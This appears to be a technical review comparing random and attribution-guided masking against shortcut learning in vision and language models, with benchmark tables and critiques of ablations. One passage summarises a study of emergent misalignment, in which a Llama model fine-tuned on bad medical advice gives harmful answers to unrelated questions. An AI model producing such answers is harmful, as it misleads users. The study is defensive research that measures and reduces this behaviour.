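Adding the masking stage to a calibrated source model raised accuracy by 0.7 points on random backgrounds and on pictures with both changes, and lowered it by 0.4 points on misleading watermarks. On 4,185 pictures, the sampling error of a single accuracy near 80% is about 0.6 points, so none of these differences is strong evidence of an effect. With an uncalibrated source model, the masking stage raised accuracy on misleading watermarks by 6.3 points, but calibration alone raised it by 7.2. The two steps seem to correct the same problem, and using both adds little.

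The pattern was similar on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 classes, each given a made-up web address as its watermark. Zhao and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet-R, which shows the same classes in forms such as drawings, cartoons and embroidery. Accuracy was 38.8% after ordinary training, 41.5% with the calibrated source model and 42.5% with full MiMu. When misleading web addresses were added to these pictures, the accuracies were 38.2%, 41.5% and 42.1%, respectively.

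The stage that contains the mask mattered a good deal for text and very little for images. Even the text result can't be attributed to the mask alone, because removing the stage also removes the distillation, the attention comparison and the final recalibration, and no ablation removes only the mask.

The recalibration alone could explain some of the shift on PAWS. It fits a separate curve for each class, so it can move the boundary between "duplicate" and "not duplicate" without changing what the network attends to.

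### Where the 20% and the 10% come from

Zhao and colleagues varied the fraction of positions masked on MNLI and ImageNet-9. Accuracy on the shifted test sets was highest with 20% of the sequence masked for text (about 26 of 128 positions) and 10% for images (about 20 of 197), and it fell when they masked less or more. They give a general range of 10% to 20% for their experiments, so each optimum is at one end of it.

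If MiMu does hide the masked positions, 20% is a plausible fraction for word overlap. In the pair "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", all five words of the second sentence also appear in the first. A model can confirm complete overlap only if it sees all five words in both sentences. All ten stay visible in 35% of random masks when 10% of tokens are masked, and in 11% when 20% are. The other masks leave partial overlap visible, which also correlates with "entailment" in training, so masking weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it.

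A 10% scattered mask, by contrast, almost never covers a whole watermark, so it probably did little to weaken that shortcut in the image experiments. The ablation is consistent with this explanation.

For a short text, the masked fraction may also differ from 20%. The 128 positions are a maximum, and padding tokens fill the unused positions in shorter pairs. The paper doesn't say whether the 26 masked positions can include padding. If they can, a 40-token pair would lose 20% of its real tokens on average, rather than 65%.

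The image figure is the weaker of the two. Full MiMu beat the calibrated source model by at most 0.7 points on ImageNet-9, so even the best N helped little, and differences between nearby values on a few thousand pictures are largely noise. Both sweeps also relied on shifted test sets, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut does not have. If Zhao and colleagues chose N on the test sets they report, their headline accuracies are also somewhat optimistic.

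### Cutout and CutMix as remedies

Zhao and colleagues compared MiMu with two older methods that alter a region of the picture. One is Cutout, though they cite the Random Erasing paper for it. The other is CutMix, which replaces the region with a piece of another training picture and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. On the three altered versions of ImageNet-9, Cutout lowered accuracy by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 points relative to ordinary training, or five to eight pictures out of 4,185. CutMix lowered it by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 points. On ImageNet-200, Cutout again made almost no difference, and CutMix lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

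These comparisons may not be fair to either method. Zhao and colleagues ran their image baselines with the settings of Li and colleagues, who retrained only the last layer of the network in their main ImageNet comparisons. Several of the baselines in MiMu score exactly the same as ordinary training. One of them, which penalises large output scores, matches it to four decimal places on ordinary pictures, random backgrounds and misleading watermarks. These matches suggest that only the last layer was retrained here too, since training the whole network differently would probably have changed the scores. If so, masking could not have taught the network new features, because the layers that compute them were frozen.

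In Li and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of Cutout and CutMix seems to have depended on training the whole network. When they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, accuracy on watermarked ImageNet pictures was 51.0% with ordinary training, 51.3% with Cutout and 50.1% with CutMix. For networks trained in full, the figures were 49.4%, 59.0% and 63.7%, respectively.

The watermark's boost to the carton class also shrank in the fully trained networks, from 40 points with ordinary training to 32 with Cutout and 22 with CutMix. Hiding or replacing regions during full training seems to reduce reliance on the watermark, though it doesn't come close to removing that reliance. Other differences between the training recipes may account for part of the reduction.

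Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a set of 8,000 training pictures in which they controlled the shortcuts. Each picture has a car at the centre, which the network has to classify as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. The background, such as an alley or a forest road, matches the car type in 95% of the pictures. So does a second object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object are chosen independently of each other, so both are mismatched with the car type in only 0.25% of the pictures, or about 20.

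The table's first column gives accuracy on test pictures weighted to match the training mix. The other columns give the drop in percentage points when one or both cues are misleading. For these results, Li and colleagues trained the whole network and averaged six runs.

| Training | Accuracy, training mix | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
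| Cutout | 97.8 | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

With ordinary training, the network is right 28% of the time when both cues mislead, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Cutout hardly changes this, but Li and colleagues used it too sparingly for a large effect to be likely. They applied it with a probability of 0.1, so about 90% of images were left whole. Even if each of the other images had lost 40% of its area, the maximum in Random Erasing, the average masked fraction would have been 4%.

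CutMix reduced the reliance on the small object by more than half and tripled the reliance on the background. The likely reason is that the box around the car takes up only a quarter of the picture and the box around the second object a sixteenth, so a pasted rectangle tends to be mostly background. CutMix assigns the label in proportion to area, which teaches the network to associate a forest road with the label "country car". Plain masking doesn't give the background a share of the label, but it can't hide the background either. On a 14×14 grid the background would cover about 135 of the 196 patches, and any reasonable mask leaves dozens of them visible.

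### Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

Many methods besides CutMix behaved like this, which is why Li and colleagues named their paper after the arcade game. Group DRO, for example, is a training method that puts extra weight on whichever group of examples the model currently handles worst. When they gave it information about which pictures had a misleading background but none about the second object, the drop caused by a misleading background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop caused by a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. Balancing the training set by the second object alone removed the reliance on that object, but the drop caused by a misleading background rose from 15.4 points to 60.2.

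On ImageNet, training on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but slightly raised reliance on the watermark. Li and colleagues point out that altering the texture leaves the watermark's characters legible and sometimes makes them stand out more.

A network learns different shortcuts at different times. After one pass through UrbanCars, the ordinary network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the second object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Methods that identify the shortcut from what a network learns early therefore pick out the background or the second object, depending on how long the network has trained.

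The evidence against Cutout is weaker than that against the other methods. Li and colleagues list it among those that amplify a shortcut on ImageNet, based on a rise in the carton boost from 30 points to 32 and a slight increase in the gap on a test of background reliance, from 5.19 points to 5.35. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so a 2-point rise on cartons amounts to one picture.

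Methods designed for a known shortcut helped far more than any general method. When Li and colleagues overlaid random watermarks on training pictures of every class, the accuracy lost to the watermark fell from 25.4 points to 5.8, even though they retrained only the last layer. Their own method trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture and combines them. On UrbanCars it cut the drops in the table to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Using it requires knowing which types of shortcut are present, as does aiming masks at a suspected cue.

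The same benchmark gives some evidence about masked pretraining. Li and colleagues compared a standard vision transformer with a masked autoencoder after further training on labelled pictures. The pretrained network lost 4.6 points of accuracy on watermarked pictures, while the standard one lost 6.7. It also relied a little less on backgrounds, but it lost more accuracy when the textures changed (65.2 points, compared with 62.6 for the standard network). The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 24 points and the standard network's by 26, a difference of one picture. Masked pretraining made the network more accurate in general but barely weakened the link between the watermark and the carton class, which the labelled training data still contained.

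### Planted patches and Waterbirds

The most recent work with planted shortcuts has mostly tested remedies other than masking, or none. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep but not of cows. A pretrained ResNet-18 quickly learned to use the square, and it often mistook sheep for cows in test pictures without it. As they raised the share of training pictures with the square, accuracy on sheep fell.

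A standard tool that highlights the regions behind a prediction highlighted the sheep itself, because the test picture had no square. Bacha and George wanted to trace such errors back to the training data and didn't try masking as a remedy. Their set-up would suit a test of masking, though, because the square is always in the same place, so an experimenter could work out beforehand how often a given mask hides it.

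Waterbirds, the usual benchmark for background shortcuts, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, so that the scene usually matches the type of bird. Alavi adds a watermark as a second known shortcut and trains on copies of the pictures edited to swap the background, add or remove the watermark, or replace the bird. The edit closest to a random mask is a random crop that keeps at least 80% of the picture, which Alavi classes as a null edit, along with flips and small colour changes.

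In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026), masking improved robustness on Waterbirds and UrbanCars but reduced it on ImageNet-9 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The experiments used one masking method on compressed versions of CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions, so the results may not carry over to random masking in ordinary training.

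Hiding more of the image made little difference. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 65.6% in a single run that kept half of the tokens and 67.2% in one that kept a third, while repeated runs at one half varied by about 2.7 points. On CelebA, the fill used for the hidden area mattered much more. In relative terms, worst-group accuracy was 17.0% lower than the uncompressed model's with zeros and 5.9% higher with a greyscale fill.

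## Random masks compared with masks chosen by content

A random mask hides a shortcut only by chance, but if a developer can find the shortcut, a targeted mask can hide it every time and leave the rest of the input unmasked. Researchers who compare the two approaches usually find the shortcut by attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's prediction. Targeted masks have outperformed random ones in these comparisons, but on images the margin has ranged from 0.4 to 39 percentage points.

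### Hiding what an image model relied on

The 39-point margin comes from *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022), an early method that later work has built on. The method first trains a network on intact pictures. For each training picture, it then computes a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the network's prediction, and zeroes out every region that scores more than two standard deviations above the picture's average. The network is then trained further, or fine-tuned, on these masked pictures with the original labels, for one pass through the data at a low learning rate. Fine-tuning for longer or at a higher learning rate made the network forget what it had learned.

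The cut-off was chosen by experiment. Cutting at the average, or one standard deviation above it, removed a large part of the image, while cutting at three standard deviations above it removed very little.

The MaskTune paper tests its method on pictures of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and in the training pictures a small blue square appeared in the top left corner of 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones. In the test set, the square appeared on every high digit and no low digit, so a network that relied only on the square would get every picture wrong. MaskTune reached 98.3% accuracy on this set. A control that hid a randomly placed window reached 59.1%, with a spread of 9 points between runs.

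The control was weak, though. Its windows ranged from 2×2 pixels to half the image's width and height, which is about 10% of the picture on average if all sizes were equally likely. If the blue square touches the corner and the window always lies inside the frame, the window fully covers the square only when it sits in that same corner, which happens in about one in 400 pictures. A random mask that hid more of the image and was used throughout training might have done better.

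A mask chosen by content also removes only the shortcut that the network currently uses. When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues planted two coloured patches, accuracy on the reversed test set was 24.7% after one round of MaskTune and 97.0% after a second round that kept the first masks and added new ones. When the second round's masks replaced the first round's, accuracy was only 30.7%, presumably because the network could go back to using the first patch.

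On more realistic data the gains were smaller, and the experiments did not include random masking as a control. In CelebA, a network can use gender as a shortcut for hair colour because blond men make up only 0.85% of the training pictures. MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy there from 47.2% to 78.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 91.3%. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8% to 86.4%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had already gained much more by cleaning the Waterbirds data. Correcting wrong labels and removing pictures that contained both kinds of bird raised worst-group accuracy under ordinary training from a published 60% to 80.8%.

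### Random, object and context masks

*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) made a fuller comparison, also with models that are now old. It started from CLIP, which handles drawings and unusual photographs fairly well. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.4% to 75.9%, but lowered its average accuracy on five harder test sets, including sketches and objects seen from odd angles, from 48.7% to 44.2%.

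To prevent this loss, they trained on intact pictures with labels and added a second loss term on altered pictures without labels. This term trains the fine-tuned network to compute the same features for an altered picture as the original CLIP does. Suppose every red admiral butterfly in the training data sits on a flower. If a mask hides the butterfly, the original network's features no longer indicate a butterfly, but those of a fine-tuned network that relies on flowers still do. The second term penalises that difference. Because the altered picture has no label, hiding the butterfly doesn't train the network to associate flowers with the label "red admiral", as it could in MaskTune.

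They compared random masks covering 25%, 50% and 75% of patches with masks that used a heat map to hide either the object or its surroundings. They tried dropping the masked patches from the input, replacing them with patches from one other picture, and replacing them with patches from several. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five harder test sets and three runs.

| Hidden patches | Left out | Filled from one picture | Filled from several |
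|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.2 | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| Surroundings | 51.1 | 52.6 | 51.1 |
| Object | 51.9 | 53.1 | 52.6 |

Applying the second loss to unmasked pictures already gave an average of 51.3%. So of the 8.9 points gained over ordinary fine-tuning, 7.1 came from matching the original network, 1.4 from random masks with refilling, and 0.4 from aiming the masks at the object. Random masks without refilling gave no gain.

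The heat map's limited accuracy helps explain why aiming the masks added so little. Xiao and colleagues checked their object masks against outlines from a separate segmentation model. Masks that hid 25% of the picture covered 48% of the object, and masks that hid 39% covered 65%. A random mask covers, on average, the same share of the object as of the picture, so the aimed masks covered less than twice as much of the object as random ones would. Aiming could help much more with the digits, because the blue square was small and random windows almost never covered it.

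The heat map and the filling both matter in a later method too. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the regions whose removal pushes the network towards a particular wrong class. The method keeps only masks that leave the prediction correct, and trains on the masked images with their original labels. With a cruder heat map, it scored 89.1% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, slightly below the 89.5% of ordinary training. A more careful search reached 91.1%. After training on the full ImageNet, the search raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 31.6% to 34.8%, and filling the hidden regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average-colour content raised it to 49.7%. The paper did not test random masks with the same filling, so randomly placed holes might have produced much of this gain too.

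They also reran the 2023 method and found almost no benefit, with gains below half a point on the two networks they trained in full. Their rerun on CLIP is not a fair test because they froze the image encoder. A frozen encoder computes the same features as the original CLIP, so the second loss would be zero no matter what the mask hides.

### Steering attention in robots

Some recent work uses a mask chosen by content as a training signal, without hiding any of the input. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained a small network to mark the parts of a camera image that matter for an instruction, such as the robot's gripper and the mug it should pick up. During fine-tuning, an extra loss pulls the attention of the robot's control model towards the marked parts. The marking network isn't needed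 after training.

Sun and colleagues tested five tasks on a real robot arm, with 30 attempts per task and condition. The extra loss raised the average success rate from 27% to 53% in scenes with distracting objects or a cabinet door open that had always been closed in training, and from 60% to 69% in familiar scenes. The method requires people to mark the relevant regions in a large set of robot videos. Sun and colleagues did not compare these marks with random ones, so the results show only the effect of the extra loss as a whole.

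### Choosing which words to hide

For text, *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses integrated gradients to find suspect tokens. This method moves in small steps from an input whose token embeddings are all zero to the real input, and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each token along the way. *DBR* applies it to a BERT model already trained in the usual way, and takes the three highest-scoring tokens in each example as the possible shortcut.

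Those tokens may also be the real evidence. In the sentence "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", the word "excellent" would score highly, and a sentiment model should use it. DBR therefore hides the three tokens with a probability that depends on the example. A very small network predicts the label from the encodings of those tokens alone. If its confidence is high, the example probably contains a shortcut, and the probability of masking is high. If its confidence is low, the tokens usually stay visible. Making the decision at random also gives the model different versions of the same example in different passes.

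The final model learns the label from the intact example, and a second loss trains it to make similar predictions for the intact and masked versions. The table gives accuracy in percent for this method, ordinary training, and hiding the three tokens every time. FEVER is a task of checking claims against evidence, and in its two "symmetric" test sets, telltale words no longer predict the label.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 | Quora | PAWS |
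|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Always hide | 83.9 | 67.4 | 85.4 | 55.1 | 64.9 | 90.3 | 41.2 |
| Hide with a probability | 84.5 | 68.6 | 86.4 | 59.2 | 66.4 | 90.7 | 41.8 |

Most of the gain on HANS and PAWS came from masking the tokens at all, and the probability added about a point. The probability mattered more on FEVER, but each symmetric set has only 712 pairs, so the sampling error of each accuracy is nearly 2 points. Accuracy on PAWS stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

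The small network may not measure what it is meant to. It reached 97% accuracy on MNLI examples from the encodings of only three tokens, while the full BERT model reaches 84.5% on new pairs with every token visible. This is probably because the encodings come from a model already trained on the same labelled examples, so they carry information about the whole sentence and its label.

Li, Tang and colleagues did not test hiding three random tokens. MiMu, which masks positions at random, gained 9.2 points on HANS over its own baseline, compared with 6.2 for DBR, but MiMu's other components may account for the larger gain.

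In a direct comparison on text, choosing masks by content had only a small advantage over random masking. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) uses the model's gradients to find suspect tokens to mask. It reports that, on the hardest transfer to a new kind of text, the performance gap was 0.244 with this method and 0.261 with random masking. The difference is about as large as the spread between runs, which was 0.015 for the gradient-based method and 0.020 for random masking.

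### Tokens dropped from the loss

A language model that learns to continue text makes a prediction at every token, so developers can also leave chosen tokens out of the loss while still showing them to the model. Experiments with this method, called loss masking, test whether choosing tokens works better than picking them at random, but not whether hiding an input helps.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 3,000 worked solutions to math problems. Their method, EKSFT, drops from the loss the tokens where the model is most uncertain and those where its predictions have drifted furthest from the original model's. Two extra loss terms keep the model uncertain and close to the original on the dropped tokens. The control dropped a random 10% of tokens and applied the same extra terms to them. The table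 gives the percentage of single attempts that solved the problem, for three sets of competition questions.

| Training | AIME | AIME25 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3 | 32.1 | 68.7 |
| 10% dropped at random | 35.0 | 26.5 | 66.0 |
| EKSFT | 45.7 | 33.4 | 68.9 |

Random dropping did much worse than guided dropping, but guided dropping did only about as well as dropping nothing. Guided dropping had a clearer advantage over ordinary training when the model had 32 attempts per problem. The random and guided methods also dropped different fractions of tokens. EKSFT selects the top 20% of tokens on each of two measures. About half of the selected tokens are in both sets, so it drops roughly 27% in total. When Liu and colleagues raised the share selected on each measure to 40%, accuracy on AIME fell to 35.0%.

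The poor result for dropping random tokens from the loss is surprising. Averaged over random choices, the loss on the remaining tokens equals the ordinary loss, so training should move in the same direction with slightly more noise. Hiding inputs, by contrast, changes the average loss. The extra loss terms in this control probably caused the harm by pushing the model toward uncertain predictions on tokens it could predict reliably.

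*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) used no such terms, and its random control behaved as this reasoning predicts. The paper studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed answers makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Like a shortcut, this is an unwanted pattern that a model picks up from part of its training data, though it isn't a shortcut in this report's sense.

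Masud and Parvez took a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice and scored each token in the training answers by how much the fine-tuning had raised its probability. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total score. Many were words of unjustified certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", and few were medical terms. They then fine-tuned a fresh, smaller Llama model on the same text and asked it eight non-medical questions, 100 times each. Training on every token gave 8.6% misaligned answers. Dropping a random 40% of tokens from the loss gave 8.0%, and dropping the highest-scoring 40% gave 0.4%. With Qwen models the figures were 4.5%, 6.4% and 0.1%, in the same order.

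Masking a random 40% of tokens leaves about 60% of the telltale words in the loss, across thousands of answers, and that was evidently enough for the model to learn the pattern. But the guided mask also removed more of what the model could learn, because high-scoring tokens tend to be the ones the original model found hardest to predict. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.3 to 12.5 on held-out bad advice. The rise was concentrated in words expressing certainty and was small for medical terms, so the model did not simply fail to learn the subject. Each condition had one training run, and guided masking needs scores from a model that has already gone wrong.

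### The case for and against random masks

Random masking requires no knowledge of the shortcut and no extra model. MaskTune requires a fully trained network before masking starts, and DBR trains two models before the final one. Chen and colleagues report that their search makes training take 1.54 times as long. A random mask also covers several shortcuts at once, while MaskTune needed a separate round of masking for the second patch.

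Random masking also avoids errors from wrong attribution scores because it doesn't use them. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) notes growing doubt that these scores reflect what a model does. Training a network to choose the useful regions itself isn't a safe alternative. Aniraj (2025) points out in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* that a selector that learns only from success on the task can prefer the shortcut. If a mask chosen by content hides the true evidence and the image keeps its label, training strengthens whatever shortcut remains.

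Even a good map of shortcut regions may not separate the shortcut from the real evidence. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), masking the regions linked to a shortcut in already trained models narrowed the performance gap on chest X-rays but widened it on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, probably because the two overlapped there.

The case against random masks is that they mostly hide useful signal. If a watermark fills 4 of 196 patches, on average 98% of the patches a random mask hides are unrelated to it. A random mask has to cover 165 patches, or 84% of the image, to hide the whole watermark in half of the pictures, while an aimed mask has to cover only the four that contain it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) illustrates how much location can matter. It mapped the image regions linked to a shortcut and weakened them while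 the model was in use. This raised a ResNet-50's score on CelebA from 68.5 to 85.1, while shifting the same maps to random places lowered it to 62.2 on average. On chest X-rays, however, the correctly placed maps barely changed the score.

Choosing masks by content can help most when the shortcut is small and a map can find it. When the shortcut is a background that fills two-thirds of the image, only a mask chosen by content can remove nearly all of it. But in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, replacing the background did no better than replacing random patches (52.6% against 52.7%).

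## Sweeps over the masked fraction in supervised image training

Masking helps against shortcuts only if the network still learns the task. Heo and colleagues measured how much masking it takes to interfere with that learning. They trained ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and deleted a fixed share of the patches from every training image. The table gives averages over three runs, with losses in thousandths.

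| Masked fraction | Validation accuracy | Training loss, intact pictures | Training loss, masked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 6.42 | n/a |
| 25% | 76.3% | 6.60 | 6.96 |
| 50% | 73.8% | 7.02 | 7.77 |
| 75% | 67.3% | 8.08 | 9.27 |

Accuracy fell at every fraction, and the drops were much larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation below 0.3 points). Dropout of hidden units gave the same pattern. Switching off 20% of the units lowered accuracy about as much as deleting half of the patches.

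### Why this is underfitting

Masking makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images. If overfitting had been the problem, masking would have raised both the training loss and the accuracy on new images. Here the training loss rose but accuracy on new images fell, so the network did worse on both sets.

The training recipe left little overfitting for masking to reduce, because it already included CutMix and Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and ran for only 100 epochs, which is short for a vision transformer. With 400 epochs, ViT-B reaches 83.5% on the same recipe. Plain masking might therefore do less harm in longer training, but Heo and colleagues did not repeat this sweep at 400 epochs.

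The loss on intact pictures could also be higher because a network trained on only 98 patches per picture then receives 196. But this mismatch can't explain the loss on masked pictures, which are what the network trained on, and that loss was also too high. Heo and colleagues found a way of training that lowered it from 7.77 to 6.89 at a masked fraction of 50%.

### A second pass on a masked copy

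Their method, MaskSub, uses the self-distillation described earlier, running the model once on the intact picture and once on a masked copy. A matching loss compares the two outputs, with the intact picture's output as a fixed target so that the loss can't pull it towards the poorer masked one. MaskSub averages this loss with the usual loss on the intact picture and updates the weights once.

In symbols, with f(x) for the network's output on picture x,

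total loss = ½ · loss(f(intact x), label) + ½ · loss(f(masked x), f(intact x) held fixed)

The table gives the results for the same 100-epoch training.

| Masked fraction of the copy | Validation accuracy | Training loss, intact pictures | Training loss, masked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.0% | 5.89 | 6.38 |
| 50% | 79.4% | 5.81 | 6.89 |
| 75% | 79.2% | 5.84 | 8.15 |

With plain masking, accuracy varied by 9 points between masked fractions of 25% and 75%. With the second pass, it varied by only 0.4 points and was higher than with ordinary training at every fraction. The loss on intact images also fell below the 6.42 reached by ordinary training, so the network trained without masking had been underfitting too.

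Training the masked copy to match the network's own output on the intact picture makes its task easy at first and harder later. The training signal at the network's output is the difference between the predicted probability and the target. Suppose an untrained network gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.1%. If the target is the true label, the difference for the correct class is almost 1, whatever the mask has hidden. If the target is the intact output, the difference is close to zero, because both outputs spread probability almost evenly across the classes. As the network learns, its intact outputs approach the labels, and matching them from a masked picture gets harder. Heo and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients from the masked pass, which started small and grew during training. The difficulty also adjusts for each picture, since a picture that the network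 cannot yet classify when intact provides only a vague target.

Removing the matching loss from MaskSub took away almost all of its gain. At 400 epochs, ViT-B scored 83.5% with ordinary training, 84.1% with MaskSub and 83.6% with MaskSub minus the matching loss. The smaller ViT-S scored 80.4%, 81.1% and 80.5%. Without the matching loss, the masked copy presumably trained on the true label, so its target was full confidence from the first step even when the mask had removed the object. It seems that the pass on intact images prevents the damage from masking and the matching loss produces the gain.

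The balance between the losses mattered less. In single 100-epoch runs, accuracy was 79.2% when the matching loss was weighted at one half or two thirds, and 78.5% at one quarter or three quarters. Adding a second or third masked copy per picture brought no further gain.

The benefit shrinks as training gets longer. For ViT-B it was 2.0 points at 100 epochs, 0.6 at 400 and 0.4 at 800. Some of the benefit comes from the extra computation. Compared with ordinary training that used the same amount of computation, ViT-B still gained 0.4 points, but ViT-S gained only 0.1 in the longest runs. ResNet-50 did slightly worse than the same network trained on ordinary images for twice as many epochs.

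### Robustness tests and caption matching

Heo and colleagues tested the 800-epoch networks, trained with half of each copy masked, on several harder sets of pictures. ViT-B's accuracy had risen by 0.4 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image networks tend to get wrong, it rose from 36.8% to 41.9%. It rose from 42.7% to 44.8% on a test that moves objects to unusual places in the picture, and from 41.5% to 43.3% on one that rotates them. On ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and embroidery, it rose by only 0.3 points.

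These tests measure general robustness. None contains a planted shortcut, so a network could improve on all of them and still rely on a watermark. Heo and colleagues ran them for only one masked fraction and did not run them on the networks trained with plain masking, so it is unknown whether more masking makes a network more robust.

They also used the method to train a small CLIP model from scratch. In each step, CLIP receives a batch of pictures and captions, computes how similar every picture is to every caption, and learns to give the true pairs the highest scores. They masked half of each picture and left the captions whole. The trained models then classified ImageNet pictures by comparing them with the class names, without training on ImageNet labels. Ordinary training gave 33.5% accuracy and plain masking 29.8%. With the second pass, in which the model had to reproduce the intact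 pictures' similarity scores from the masked ones, accuracy was 37.6%.

This model used 32×32 patches, so a standard 224×224 image has only 49 patches, and the mask leaves about 25. Another reason plain masking hurt may be that captions often mention several things, and half an image often no longer contains all of them.

### Light masking without a second pass

Plain masking gave a small benefit in some experiments. Hong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried three mask patterns on ImageNet in *MaskAnyNet*. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to between 71.9% and 72.1% for ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and from 79.5% to about 79.9% for ViT-B. Chance differences between runs could explain part of these gains. By contrast, ViT-B lost 1.1 points at 25% masking in the experiments of Heo and colleagues.

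The training recipes probably account for the difference. Hong, Hu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, twice as long. They also advise adjusting the probability of applying masking, which suggests that they left some training images unmasked.

Their full method cuts out the hidden parts, stitches them into a smaller picture, enlarges it and passes it through the network's early layers alongside the masked picture. This raised ResNet-34 to 73.1%. When they varied the masked fraction, accuracy peaked at 25% for all three patterns. But that peak is little evidence of how much of an image a network can do without, because the network still receives the hidden parts. It would also receive a hidden watermark. The paper's ViT-B figures also call for caution, since it reports 81.07% for the full method in one comparison and 79.51%, the same as the baseline, in another.

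The choice of patches to mask can matter as much as the number. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Autoencoders are Robust Data Augmentors*, masked ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with a small pretrained network, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Accuracy was 76.3% without masking and 77.2% with random masking. It rose to 77.9% when the mask covered the patches that received the least attention in the filling network, which tend to be background, and fell to 75.2% when it covered those that received the most. Their search over masked fractions, which peaked at 40%, was for training the filling network, so it doesn't show how much to mask when training a classifier.

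### A different fraction for each picture

A developer can also vary the masked fraction from picture to picture. Shi and Wang (2023), in *Bridging The Gaps Between Token Pruning and Full Pre-training via Masked Fine-tuning*, did this to train networks that keep working when developers discard patches to save computation. They took a ViT-B that had already gone through masked pretraining and fine-tuned it on ImageNet labels for 100 epochs. For each picture, they chose at random whether to mask 0, 25, 50 or 75% of it. A second loss pushed the network's predictions towards those of a teacher, a separate copy already fine-tuned on intact pictures.

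They also tried fixed fractions and drawing the fraction from other sets. The table lists each setting by the average fraction it masks, with accuracy on unmasked images.

| Masked fraction in training | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0 | 83.3% |
| 25% fixed | 25% | 83.4% |
| Seven values from 0 to 50% | 25% | 83.7% |
| 0, 25, 50 or 75% | 37.5% | 83.4% |
| 50% fixed | 50% | 83.0% |
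| Thirteen values from 0 to 95% | 50% | 82.9% |
| 75% fixed | 75% | 81.5% |
| Seven values from 50% to 100% | 75% | 81.6% |

Accuracy on unmasked images closely followed the average masked fraction, whether the fraction was fixed or varied. Varying it helped most at an average of 25%, where it raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

The teacher accounts for some of these scores. Without it, the mixture of four fractions reached 82.9%, below the 83.3% of ordinary fine-tuning, which also had no teacher. Masking itself may therefore have contributed nothing to the 0.1-point gain.

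Masking half of every image lowered this network's accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 3.6 points for the network that Heo and colleagues trained from scratch. This network had already learned to work from partial images in pretraining, and the teacher's predictions are an easier target than the labels. When training started from random weights, Shi and Wang's method reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the usual recipe.

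Training on a mixture of masked fractions helps mainly when patches are missing at test time. With 95% of the patches hidden, which leaves about ten, the network trained this way classified 45.2% of images correctly, against 4.1% for DeiT, a vision transformer trained on intact images. That comparison favors the mixture because DeiT had no masked pretraining. In a fairer comparison, where both methods started from the same pretrained network, fine-tuning with a fixed masked fraction beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15.1 points with 95% hidden and lost 1.8 points on intact images. Shi and Wang's text gives that fraction as 25%, but the 1.8-point loss matches only their run at 75%.

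A network that is robust to missing patches can still rely on shortcuts. If it can identify an object from ten random patches, it must often do so from patches of background, so it may even have learned to use the background more.

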